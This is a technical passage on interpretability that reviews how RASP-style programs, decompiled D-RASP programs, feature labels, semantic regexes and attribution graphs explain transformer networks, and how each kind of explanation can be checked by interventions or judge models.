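InterpBench, a collection of networks by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, addresses this problem. Khan and colleagues describe it as retraining Tracr networks with Strict Interchange Intervention Training, which makes interchange interventions during training and adjusts the weights until the new network responds as the compiled one does. The procedure also penalises any contribution from components outside the known circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained networks, but researchers still know which component carries each variable.

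The four lines of RASP for frac_prevs don't name any network components, so a checker that intervenes on the network needs a map from the program to the components as well as the program itself. InterpBench supplies this correspondence map, which ties `is_x` to the first-layer MLP. Tracr had put the averaging in head 0 of the second layer, but after retraining it is in head 2. Khan and colleagues use 84 of the InterpBench networks and also derive role labels for the components from the networks' programs.

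Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar. A method that fails to find a known program is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Even a method that passes may fail on a trained network.

### A dialect for trained networks

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) go in the other direction, training small transformers in the usual way and extracting programs from them. Earlier attempts used Tracr-generated networks or transformers designed to be readable.

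Their programs use a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which has two types of variables. An activation variable holds a vector at each position, and a selector variable holds a number for each pair of positions. Every program starts with the activation variables `token` and `pos`. Both are one-hot, meaning each vector has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere. If the alphabet is "x", "a", "b" and "d", `token` is (1, 0, 0, 0) wherever the letter is "x".

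A `select` line scores how strongly position $i$ should read from position $s$:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

Here $v_q$ and $v_k$ are activation variables and $A$ is a matrix in the program. If both variables are `token` and $A$ is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when the letters are the same and 0 otherwise. A simpler version of `select` uses only $v_k$, so some positions get a high score from every query position.

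An `aggregate` line adds up one or more selectors, turns the total scores into weights and averages a variable $w$:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s\le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s'\le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}\; w(s)$$

With no selectors, all the scores are 0, so every position up to $i$ gets the same weight. An `element_wise_op` line applies a function at each position, and a `project` line multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The program adds up the scores from its `project` lines to make its prediction.

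D-RASP differs from other dialects mainly in the softmax in `aggregate`. In the original RASP, a selector either includes a position or leaves it out, whereas a trained head can give 70 percent of its weight to one position and spread the rest. C-RASP, a dialect built around counting, does not allow such unequal weights, and B-RASP cannot spread attention over an unlimited number of positions. But theorists rely on C-RASP to predict which tasks a transformer can learn, so Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP if they leave out `pos`, round their intermediate results and use only certain values in their matrices.

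### Translating every path

The translation starts from the sum that enters the first layer, $E\,\texttt{token} + P\,\texttt{pos}$, where $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices for tokens and positions. An attention head multiplies this sum at one position by the same kind of sum at another:

$$(E\,\texttt{token} + P\,\texttt{pos})^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,\texttt{token} + P\,\texttt{pos})$$

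Multiplying out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` line. The token-to-token term, for example, has the matrix $A = E^\top Q^\top K E$. Its rows and columns stand for letters, even though $Q$ and $K$ act on dimensions with no obvious meaning. The head's output becomes two `aggregate` lines, one that averages `token` and one that averages `pos`. The MLP becomes an `element_wise_op` line that takes all these variables as inputs.

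Later layers work the same way but have more variables to combine. Each variable represents one path through the network, such as "the token, averaged by head 2 of the first layer and then by head 1 of the second". The residual stream at any layer is a weighted sum of these variables, which links the program to the network in a way that a plain RASP program does not.

Layer normalisation is an obstacle to an exact translation. Before each head and MLP, a GPT-2-style network subtracts the mean of the vector $x$ and divides by the spread of its values, which depends on the input. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this division:

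$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta$$

Huang and colleagues prove that if the two sides are exactly equal, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the network on every input. In trained networks the two sides are only approximately equal, and the method tests whether they are close enough. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to work without the division, with little loss of performance.

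The resulting program is faithful but usually far too long to read. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head adds a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the count by five, and treating each MLP input separately doubles it. Two variables at the start become 20 after one layer and 20,000 after four. The number of `select` lines grows even faster because every variable can combine with every other. With four heads per layer, a one-layer network translates into 56 lines and a four-layer network into 16,201,616.

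### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines make little difference to the output, so Huang and colleagues remove them by intervention. Each connection in the network gets a gate. An open gate passes on the real value, and a closed gate passes on a constant that is the same for every input and position. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{pruned network})\big] + \lambda\cdot(\text{expected number of open gates})$$

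where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches the network less closely. The same training finds the constants that replace the division in layer normalisation.

To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components. It then translates only the remaining connections into paths and prunes those, and does the same for individual `select` lines.

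Unlike the counterfactual values in MIB, the constants also remove information that two inputs share, such as the positions in frac_prevs. But training chooses the constants that hurt the pruned network least. A part can therefore be pruned even though setting it to zero would change the network's behavior.

The next step replaces learned matrices and functions with named primitives from a library. The primitive `k==q` selects positions whose value equals the reading position's, and `k==q-1` selects the preceding position. The elementwise primitives include one that leaves its input unchanged and one that "hardens" it, turning a vector into a one-hot vector at its largest entry. The method tries each primitive in the network and keeps it if the predictions still match closely enough.

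Most of the learned parts don't match any primitive. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of `select` operations, 30 percent of `project` operations and 19 percent of MLP operations. The method simplifies the remaining matrices by training their entries to be zero or whole numbers where possible. A person then has to interpret these matrices, usually from a heatmap.

Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 percent of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that does. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the network at every position the network is trained on. For a task with 50 output tokens, the program would have to match about 99.8 percent of individual tokens if its errors were independent. The threshold is much easier to reach on a task with one yes/no answer, where a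 guess matches half the time. The program is compared with the network's prediction rather than the correct answer, so reproducing a network's mistake counts as a match.

### What the method recovered

Huang and colleagues trained networks with up to four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. The algorithmic tasks included sorting, copying, counting and finding the most frequent letter. For the formal languages, the network had to output at each step which symbols could come next. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens. They also tested the networks on inputs of up to 150, because theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task.

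| Tasks | Best network works on longer inputs | Decompiled | Best network fails on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The successful programs were often very short. On the task of predicting the most frequent letter, the 56-line and 16-million-line translations both shrank to the same three lines, which average the one-hot tokens, use the resulting shares as scores and predict the highest-scoring letter.

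The program for balanced brackets nested up to four deep is almost as short. The letter "a" opens a bracket and "b" closes one. With more descriptive variable names, it looks like this:

```
shares  = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores  = element_wise_op(shares)
logits  = project(scores, op=identity)
allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 computes the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker. After the start marker and "a a b", these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Line 2 turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol. It allows another "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the start marker. Since the start marker appears only once, this condition holds when fewer than four brackets are open. In the example, 1/2 − 1/4 is less than 4 × 1/4, so the program allows another "a". After "a a a a", the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The two sides are then equal,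 so the program rules out a fifth "a". Line 2 also allows "b" if there are more "a"s than "b"s, and allows the string to end if there are equal numbers of each.

No primitive matched line 2, so the program still runs the network's own learned function there. The threshold rule is a human summary of that function, based on its outputs for sample inputs. The program runs without this summary, but the readable explanation depends on it, and the 90 percent test doesn't check it.

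By contrast, in the program for copying a string without repeated tokens, primitives replace all the operations. Its two pairs of `select` and `aggregate` lines, which were recovered automatically from a trained network, match the usual explanation of induction heads.

The programs were fairly stable. When Huang and colleagues retrained the network for the most-frequent-letter task with ten random seeds, pruning left seven different graphs, but all ten networks gave the same program. For 10 of the 21 networks they examined, every pruning run with a match above 90 percent led to the same program.

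### When decompilation fails

Decompilation failed for all six tasks on which even the best network did not generalise, including addition and checking whether the number of 1s is even. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to the networks, which may rely on a tangle of heuristics that no short program can express.

The training record for the copying task fits this interpretation. After 1,400 steps, the network was right on 99.9 percent of inputs with up to 50 tokens but 81 percent of those with more than 100, and decompilation failed. The finished network was right on about 99 percent of the longest inputs, and decompilation succeeded. Good performance on the training lengths therefore didn't guarantee that decompilation would produce a short program.

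The method may be too strict for these networks, because a program must also match their erratic answers on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three could be decompiled. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once a constant replaced the division in layer normalisation.

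A failed decompilation is only weak evidence that no short program exists. The method recovered similar programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, even though that network was perfect at every length tested. It failed because the assumption about layer normalisation did not hold, which was also true for four other languages on which the network generalised well. Those networks may use layer normalisation's division as part of their algorithm, and D-RASP cannot express that division.

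The link between generalisation and decompilation is also weaker across random seeds. For one version of the copying task, all ten networks generalised but only seven could be decompiled. For a task that interleaves three bit sequences, none of the ten networks generalised in the architecture tested, but two could be decompiled. The overall pattern supports the conjecture, but a successful decompilation doesn't reliably show that a network will work on longer inputs.

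### Two programs with the same outputs

D-RASP also offers a way to compute frac_prevs without marking any letters. If we let `project` output a single number, and ignore the start marker, two lines are enough:

```
a1    = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
share = project(a1, op=[1 0 0 0])
```

At the third position of "x a x b", the first line averages (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) to get (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0). The second line reads the entry for "x", which is 2/3. The RASP program works in the opposite order, picking out the "x"s and then averaging. Because averaging is linear, the two programs give the same outputs on every row of every length. A hidden test that only compares outputs can never distinguish them, however many inputs it contains.

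An interchange intervention on the first-layer MLP can distinguish them. The table shows the outputs for "x a x b" when the checker takes one value from "a a x b".

| Intervention at the first position | Mark, then average | Average the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Swap the MLP's output | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |
| Swap the token the head reads, but not the MLP's output | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 |

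Khan and colleagues' agent swapped the MLP's output in the InterpBench network and saw nearly the full effect, so the network marks the letters first. Swapping the second-layer head's output would not have distinguished the two programs, because both have the share of "x" at that point.

The D-RASP method would probably hide this difference. If an MLP reads only `token`, a matrix with one column for each letter can reproduce its output exactly. The method would therefore replace the MLP with the primitive that leaves its input unchanged and move the marking into a later matrix. The pruned graph would still show a path through the MLP, but the simplified program would no longer contain a marking step. Huang and colleagues say that their programs don't depend on which layer or head implements a mechanism. This helps researchers recognise the same algorithm in different networks, but a checker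 also needs the path, which shows where to intervene.

The 90 percent criterion also compares outputs. The method does use interventions to build the program. It replaces parts of the network and lets the rest run, which resembles the replaceability axioms of Palumbo and colleagues. But unlike causal abstraction, the criterion doesn't require a swap to change the program and the network in the same way.

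Networks with the same outputs can differ by more than the order of two steps. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two count to detect duplicates. Using a technique from InterpBench's developers, they made 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy did not reveal which program a network used.

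Sun and Toneva could still tell the programs apart from the networks' internal activations. Their method takes two networks and makes a variant of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its own original than to those of the other network. If $s$ is the number of times this is true in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

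$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks use the same mechanism, a variant should be closer to its own original half the time, so $s = n$ and the score is 1. If it is always closer to its own original, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. Networks with different sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other, but 0.01 with networks that counted.

This method compares networks without analyzing a program, so it can't identify which line of a submission is wrong. It could still complement a program checker, which could compile the submitted program, make retrained variants and measure whether their activations resemble those of the network under study. A low score would count against the program even if all its outputs were right.

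### What programs express well and badly

Programs are most useful when one procedure applies to inputs of many lengths. A circuit with a separate node for every position needs a schema to line up sentences of different lengths. For the copying task, it would also need connections from every position, because the token to copy could be anywhere. The program expresses all these connections in one `aggregate` line. Its length also doesn't depend on the network's width. Huang and colleagues recovered equivalent programs from a network with 256 dimensions that finds the most frequent letter and one with 16 dimensions that finds the most frequent bit.

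Unnamed learned matrices are harder to turn into an explanation. A checker can run a `select` line with any matrix, but a reader needs to know what the matrix does. In the sorting program, a person can see from a heatmap that one matrix gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The format doesn't require such a description, so a submission could consist entirely of unexplained matrices and still match the network.

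The matrices also grow with the vocabulary, because many of them have a row and a column for every token. This is manageable for the 150 numbers in the sorting task, but GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so one such matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Some recovered programs need even larger variables. One program for copying strings with repeated letters stores combinations of three tokens in a variable whose size is the cube of the vocabulary size.

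Factual knowledge has a similar problem. A program could list each city's country in a table, but the table would restate the network's answers without explaining how it finds them. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, given the variety of grammar and world knowledge in its training data.

Their method also assumes that the network adds a position vector to each token at the input, as GPT-2 does, so that `pos` can be a separate variable from the start. Many current language models instead rotate the queries and keys inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position. The four-term expansion doesn't cover this, and translating these models would need a different kind of `select`.

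Huang and colleagues suggest that language models may still contain small programs for particular tasks, since researchers have found induction heads in them. Such a program could be quite incomplete. Redwood Research tested the usual explanation of induction heads and found that it closed only about a third of the gap in loss.

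## How can labels on features be checked?

RASP programs suit short, exact procedures, but much of what a language model computes depends on what words mean. Researchers who study this side of a model usually start with smaller claims. They split its activations into features and state what kind of text makes each feature active. A submission is then a list of features with a label for each:

```
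feature 1:  the word "on"
feature 2:  days of the week
feature 3:  times followed by "p.m."
...
```

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which determines each one's direction in the network's activations, so the checker only has to test whether the label is right. One published set has 24,576 features for a single layer of GPT-2 small, too many for people to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the labels instead. This model, the explainer, is given 40 snippets on which a feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and describes what they have in common. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

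### How a label becomes a prediction

A program can't run the label "days of the week". A second language model, the judge, has to read it and make predictions, which the checker compares with the feature's real activations. Four tests are common:

- In detection, the judge reads whole texts and decides which of them activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
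- For clarity, the judge writes new texts that fit the label, and the checker runs them through the network.
- For faithfulness, the checker sets the feature to several strengths while the network continues random texts, and the judge decides which continuations fit the label.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives that need less compute than simulation, an older test in which the judge predicts the activation at every token. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) defined clarity and this version of faithfulness in *FADE*.

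Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts that activate the feature and texts that don't:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{active}) + P(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\big)$$

Suppose a feature is active on "the", but only in phrases such as "three times the size", and its label is "the word 'the'". The checker uses 50 active and 50 inactive texts. In fuzzing, "the" is marked in every active text, while the marks in all but two of the inactive texts fall on other words. The score is ½(50/50 + 48/50) = 0.98. Detection uses no marks. If 40 of the inactive texts contain "the", the score is ½(50/50 + 10/50) = 0.60. Paulo and colleagues point out that a label that names the right tokens but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

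Clarity compares the feature's activations on the judge's texts, $a_{\text{label}}$, with those on random texts:

$$\text{clarity} = \big|\,2\,P(a_{\text{label}} > a_{\text{random}}) - 1\,\big|$$

The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept with low or negative activations, but it also lets a label and its opposite both score 1. If a feature marks every letter that is *not* "x", the label "x" still scores 1 because it separates the two sets of texts perfectly, though in the wrong direction. Detection would score that label 0.

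For faithfulness, let $R_0$ be the share of continuations that fit the label when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the largest share at any strength tried. If $R_{\max}$ is at least $R_0$, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If 1 out of 10 continuations fits at zero strength and 7 out of 10 fit at the best strength, this is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.67. Some features are easier to label by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

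### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both errors with a neuron that is active on pets. The table scales the example up to 100,000 texts, of which 100 mention pets. Recall is the share of active texts that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting texts that are active. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

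| Label | Texts that fit | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Pets | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animals | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |

The label "animals" is wrong about half of the texts it fits, yet its balanced accuracy is almost perfect, because the 100 texts it gets wrong are a tiny share of the 99,900 inactive ones. If a checker draws 50 inactive texts at random, the sample will include none of those 100 about 95 percent of the time, and the label will then score exactly 1. Sparse autoencoders are trained to produce features that are rarely active, so such an imbalance between active and inactive texts is normal.

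Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of a label's correct matches or adding as many random wrong ones. A good score should fall in both cases. On real neurons, balanced accuracy fell in 99 percent of cases when correct matches were removed, but in only 54 percent when wrong ones were added. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. But correlation failed when half of the texts were those with the highest activations, which is how researchers usually compute it for simulation.

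Texts written by the judge, by contrast, are poor at exposing labels that are too narrow. If a pets feature is labelled "dogs", every text the judge writes will activate it, so clarity is perfect even though the label leaves out cats. Clarity is better at exposing broad labels. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". The label scored well on natural texts but badly on clarity, because it is too unspecific to lead the judge to write texts that contain the expression.

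| Test | "Animals" for a pets feature | "Dogs" for a pets feature |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or fuzzing, random inactive texts | Usually missed | Caught |
| Clarity | Caught if the judge writes about other animals | Missed |
| Faithfulness | Usually missed | Caught if steering also produces cats |

The entries for faithfulness follow from its formula. A continuation about a cat fits the label "animals" as well as it fits "pets", so the broader label scores no lower unless the network often writes about animals anyway.

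### How stable the scores are

A label's score also depends on how the label was produced and tested. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random sample, the explainer and the wording of the label, and compared the effects with that of changing the type of autoencoder. On both models tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent.

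Average scores hide much of the variation between samples. The ten features with the best detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as little as chance would predict. Detection was still the most stable test overall, and its scores changed little when the researchers paraphrased a label. Fuzzing scores changed a lot after paraphrasing, which suggests that the judge responds to a label's wording as well as its meaning. These results concern whether scores are repeatable, which a leaderboard for labels would require.

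The way a checker selects and marks its texts can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The active texts are 17 tokens long, usually with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language-model judges had 0.838. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from Neuronpedia's code. With random marks on the inactive texts, the rule would score 0.880.

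Chen found no sign that the judges used this shortcut, although only 16 texts per judge could have revealed it. Still, 0.838 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and a simple one is the judge's score when given another feature's label. In a simulation test on randomly cropped texts, one judge reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels.

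### Labels with a grammar

Prose labels are often wordy, and two labels for the same feature can look unrelated. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace them with a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element to the language whenever a recurring pattern needed one. The complete language fits in a few lines:

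```
[:symbol color:]                               "color" exactly
[:lexeme color:]                               "colors", "coloring"
[:field color:]                                "red", "blue"
@{:context politics:}([:field color:])         "a blue state", not "blue skies"
[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]                  a time, then "p.m."
[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]                   "and" or "or"
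[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]   "a red rose", "a daisy"
```

A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches any form of a word, and a field matches anything in a category of meaning. A context restricts a pattern to texts on a certain topic. Patterns can follow one another, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes the pattern before it optional.

Because the labels have a fixed structure, a program can analyse them without a judge. Boggust and colleagues counted the elements in the labels of 1,000 features per layer and found that later layers needed longer labels with more fields. This agrees with earlier evidence that later layers represent more complex concepts.

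### Comparison with prose

Boggust and colleagues generated labels for 100 features per layer in each of three feature sets, one from GPT-2 small and two from Gemma-2 2B. They used GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge, and compared semantic regexes with two standard ways of prompting for prose labels. Max-acts shows the explainer 20 snippets with the active words highlighted, while token-act-pair shows it five snippets as lists of tokens and activations.

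The regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts descriptions and 55 for token-act-pair descriptions. For one feature with the regex `[:symbol 54:]`, the max-acts description was a sentence about years, times and "numeric reference".

They also judged the regexes to be as accurate as prose labels. The table gives the average scores for GPT-2. Responsiveness measures how well activations separate natural texts that fit the label from those that don't. Purity uses the same texts but penalises strong activations on texts that don't fit.

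| Score | token-act-pair | max-acts | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

These numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the regexes are roughly as good as prose for generating texts that activate a feature and somewhat worse on most other tests. Max-acts has the higher average on every score here and on 17 of 18 across the three sets of features. Boggust and colleagues tested whether the regexes were at most 5 percent worse than prose. The regexes passed for clarity on all three sets, but for detection only on GPT-2 and for responsiveness only on the larger Gemma set. On purity, they did worse than both kinds of prose on all three sets.

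It's unclear how much of the gap comes from the language itself. The explainer received 10 snippets for each regex but 20 for each max-acts label, and the threshold for highlighting a token also differed. Both explainer and judge had only a short description of the notation in the prompt, and Boggust and colleagues saw them misinterpret its elements. On a sample of 520 features, using the stronger GPT-4o for both roles raised the purity of the regexes from 0.68 to 0.74, but it also raised the purity of the max-acts labels from 0.81 to 0.86.

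The regexes were more consistent. For each of five random features per layer of GPT-2, the explainer wrote five labels from different samples of the active texts. The regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for token-act-pair and 0 percent for max-acts. Consistent labels make duplicate features easier to find. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both got the label `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers". A program still can't rely on exact matches, because two thirds of the repeated labels differed and the language allows several ways to write the same pattern.

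In a user study, 24 AI experts read labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation on the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with the regex as with the prose label for 9 of the 12 features. One feature was active on forms of "expected to", but its prose label also included anticipation and predictions about the future. One participant therefore wrote a near miss about not knowing the meaning of "expected to", which activated the feature strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, avoids this mistake because it specifies only the wording.

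A prose label worked better for a feature that responds to days of the week inside full sentences. Given the label `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote only "Monday", which barely activated the feature. Boggust and colleagues had chosen features for which both labels were accurate, so the study measured how well people understand correct labels, not whether they would notice a wrong one.

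### The judge behind the grammar

An ordinary program could check some semantic regexes without a language model. It can search for a symbol as an exact string and handle sequences, alternatives and optional parts as in any regular expression. Lexemes would need a dictionary of word forms. But no fixed rule determines whether "teal" belongs to `[:field color:]`, or whether a text about a mayor's garden is in the context of politics. A language model has to decide such cases, so the checker is only partly formal.

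In the published tests, GPT-4o-mini judged every part of the label, including the symbols. Some of its instructions are flawed. The detection prompt includes a solved example in which "I hope you guys LOVE her" does *not* match `[:symbol you guys:]`, although it contains that exact phrase. The example probably comes from fuzzing, where the marks would be on the wrong words. The definition of a symbol also doesn't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit".

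Different judge models can give the same label different scores. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether texts expressed a feature's label clearly, partly or not at all. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated "not at all" and 79 percent of those it rated "clearly", but only 45 percent of those it rated "partly". FADE leaves out the texts rated "partly" when calculating a score. This makes the score depend less on the judge, but may also discard the borderline texts that would show that a label is slightly too broad or too narrow.

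### What a label cannot state

The marker in frac_prevs is easy to label as `[:symbol x:]`. A program can check this label without a judge by comparing the mark at each position with the letter there. The same check can reject the rival explanation, which would need a label listing every other letter. A circuit file would not contain enough information to tell the two explanations apart.

This kind of label can't describe the second step, averaging. A semantic regex either matches or doesn't, so it can sort positions into at most two groups. On rows of up to four letters, the running share takes seven values: 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. For example, the label "an 'x' here or earlier", which the language can express for short rows by using optional letters, matches the last position of both "x a" and "x a x", although the shares there are 1/2 and 2/3. Asking the judge to predict numbers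 would not help, because the language cannot count or divide.

A prose label could describe the feature as "the fraction of letters so far that are 'x'". In detection, the judge would only have to say whether the feature is active, which is true whenever an "x" has appeared, so the vaguer label "an 'x' has appeared" would get the same score. Even a correct label for the fraction would describe the result of the averaging without stating that the network computes it from the marks. A list of separate labels doesn't record such relations between features.

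### Joining the labels in a graph

An attribution graph adds these relations. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method in 2025, replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. It then traces how the features influence one another on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version that works with open models. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

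The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and error nodes, which represent what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The public library, *circuit-tracer*, computes an edge weight for each direct effect of a token, feature or error node on another feature or on an output. The graph therefore has nodes that can each be labeled with a concept, unlike a circuit over heads and MLPs.

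If we treat the mark in the compiled frac_prevs network as a feature, the main part of the graph for the third position of "x a x b" looks like this:

```
nodes
  token "x" at position 1
  token "x" at position 3
  mark at position 1     label: [:symbol x:]   activation: 1
  mark at position 3     label: [:symbol x:]   activation: 1
  output at position 3   value: 2/3

edges
  token at position 1 -> mark at position 1     1
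  token at position 3 -> mark at position 3     1
  mark at position 1  -> output                 1/3
  mark at position 3  -> output                 1/3
```

The mark at position 2 is missing because it is inactive. The two edges into the output add up to 2/3. The graph shows which marks the network combined and how much each contributed. The graph for the fourth position would have edges of 1/4. A reader can infer from several graphs that the network divides by the position, but no single graph shows that rule.

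### Grouping and relabelling

Graphs for language models are much larger. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) pruned graphs from Gemma-2 2B by removing the nodes with the least influence on the output. Light pruning left about 585 features per graph, and heavy pruning left 40 to 80. Many of these features stand for nearly the same thing. For example, several relate to Texas on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

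Researchers therefore combine similar features into groups called supernodes and label each group. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. The interface of *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets users define such groups, draw edges between them and intervene on a whole group at once. Researchers often have to rewrite the automatic labels as well, because those labels describe the texts that activate a feature rather than the feature's role on the graph's prompt. For example, if a feature promotes the next word "Austin", the label "say Austin" is more useful than a description of the texts that come before that word.

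Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group the features. For each feature, it wrote a description from five active texts and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then formed groups from the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest and merged duplicates. This cost between 5 and 60 cents per graph.

They compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated. When a judge had to pick the one feature description out of ten that belonged to a group, it succeeded 67 percent of the time for human-made groups and 81 to 83 percent for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because it forms its groups from such descriptions. When the judge had to pick out texts that activate a feature in the group, the scores were about 82 percent for both.

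The automatic method doesn't use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position, the information that distinguishes an attribution graph from a list of labels. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

### Testing the graph

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores that measure how much of the graph the groups account for. Completeness is the share of the influence entering the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features. Replacement is the share of influence from input tokens to outputs that passes through grouped features. Both help detect missing parts, but neither depends on the labels, so giving the Texas group a wrong label would not change either score.

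Interventions provide better evidence. Given 100 prompts for the capital of the state or country containing a certain city, Patel and colleagues' method found a group for the state or country in 97. Setting that group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely. Both effects occurred on prompts the model originally answered correctly and on those it got wrong.

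Suppressing any set of influential features might damage the answer, so the experiment needs a control. *Probe Prompting* compares each labelled group with random features from outside all the groups, matched in number and distribution over layers. If suppressing the labelled group has a much larger effect, the damage depends on which features are suppressed, not just how many.

This result is still weak evidence for the label, since suppressing the group should reduce "Austin" whether its correct label is "Texas" or "southern states". A swap can help distinguish the two labels. If "Texas" is correct, replacing the group with features from a prompt about Oakland should make the model answer "Sacramento".

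## Can an explanation be checked by proof or calculation instead of intervention?

Intervention tests, such as replacing a "Texas" group with features from another prompt, check an explanation only on the prompts that someone tries. A submission can instead include an argument that lets a program calculate, from the weights, how the network behaves on all inputs of a stated kind. The result is either a proven bound or an estimate.

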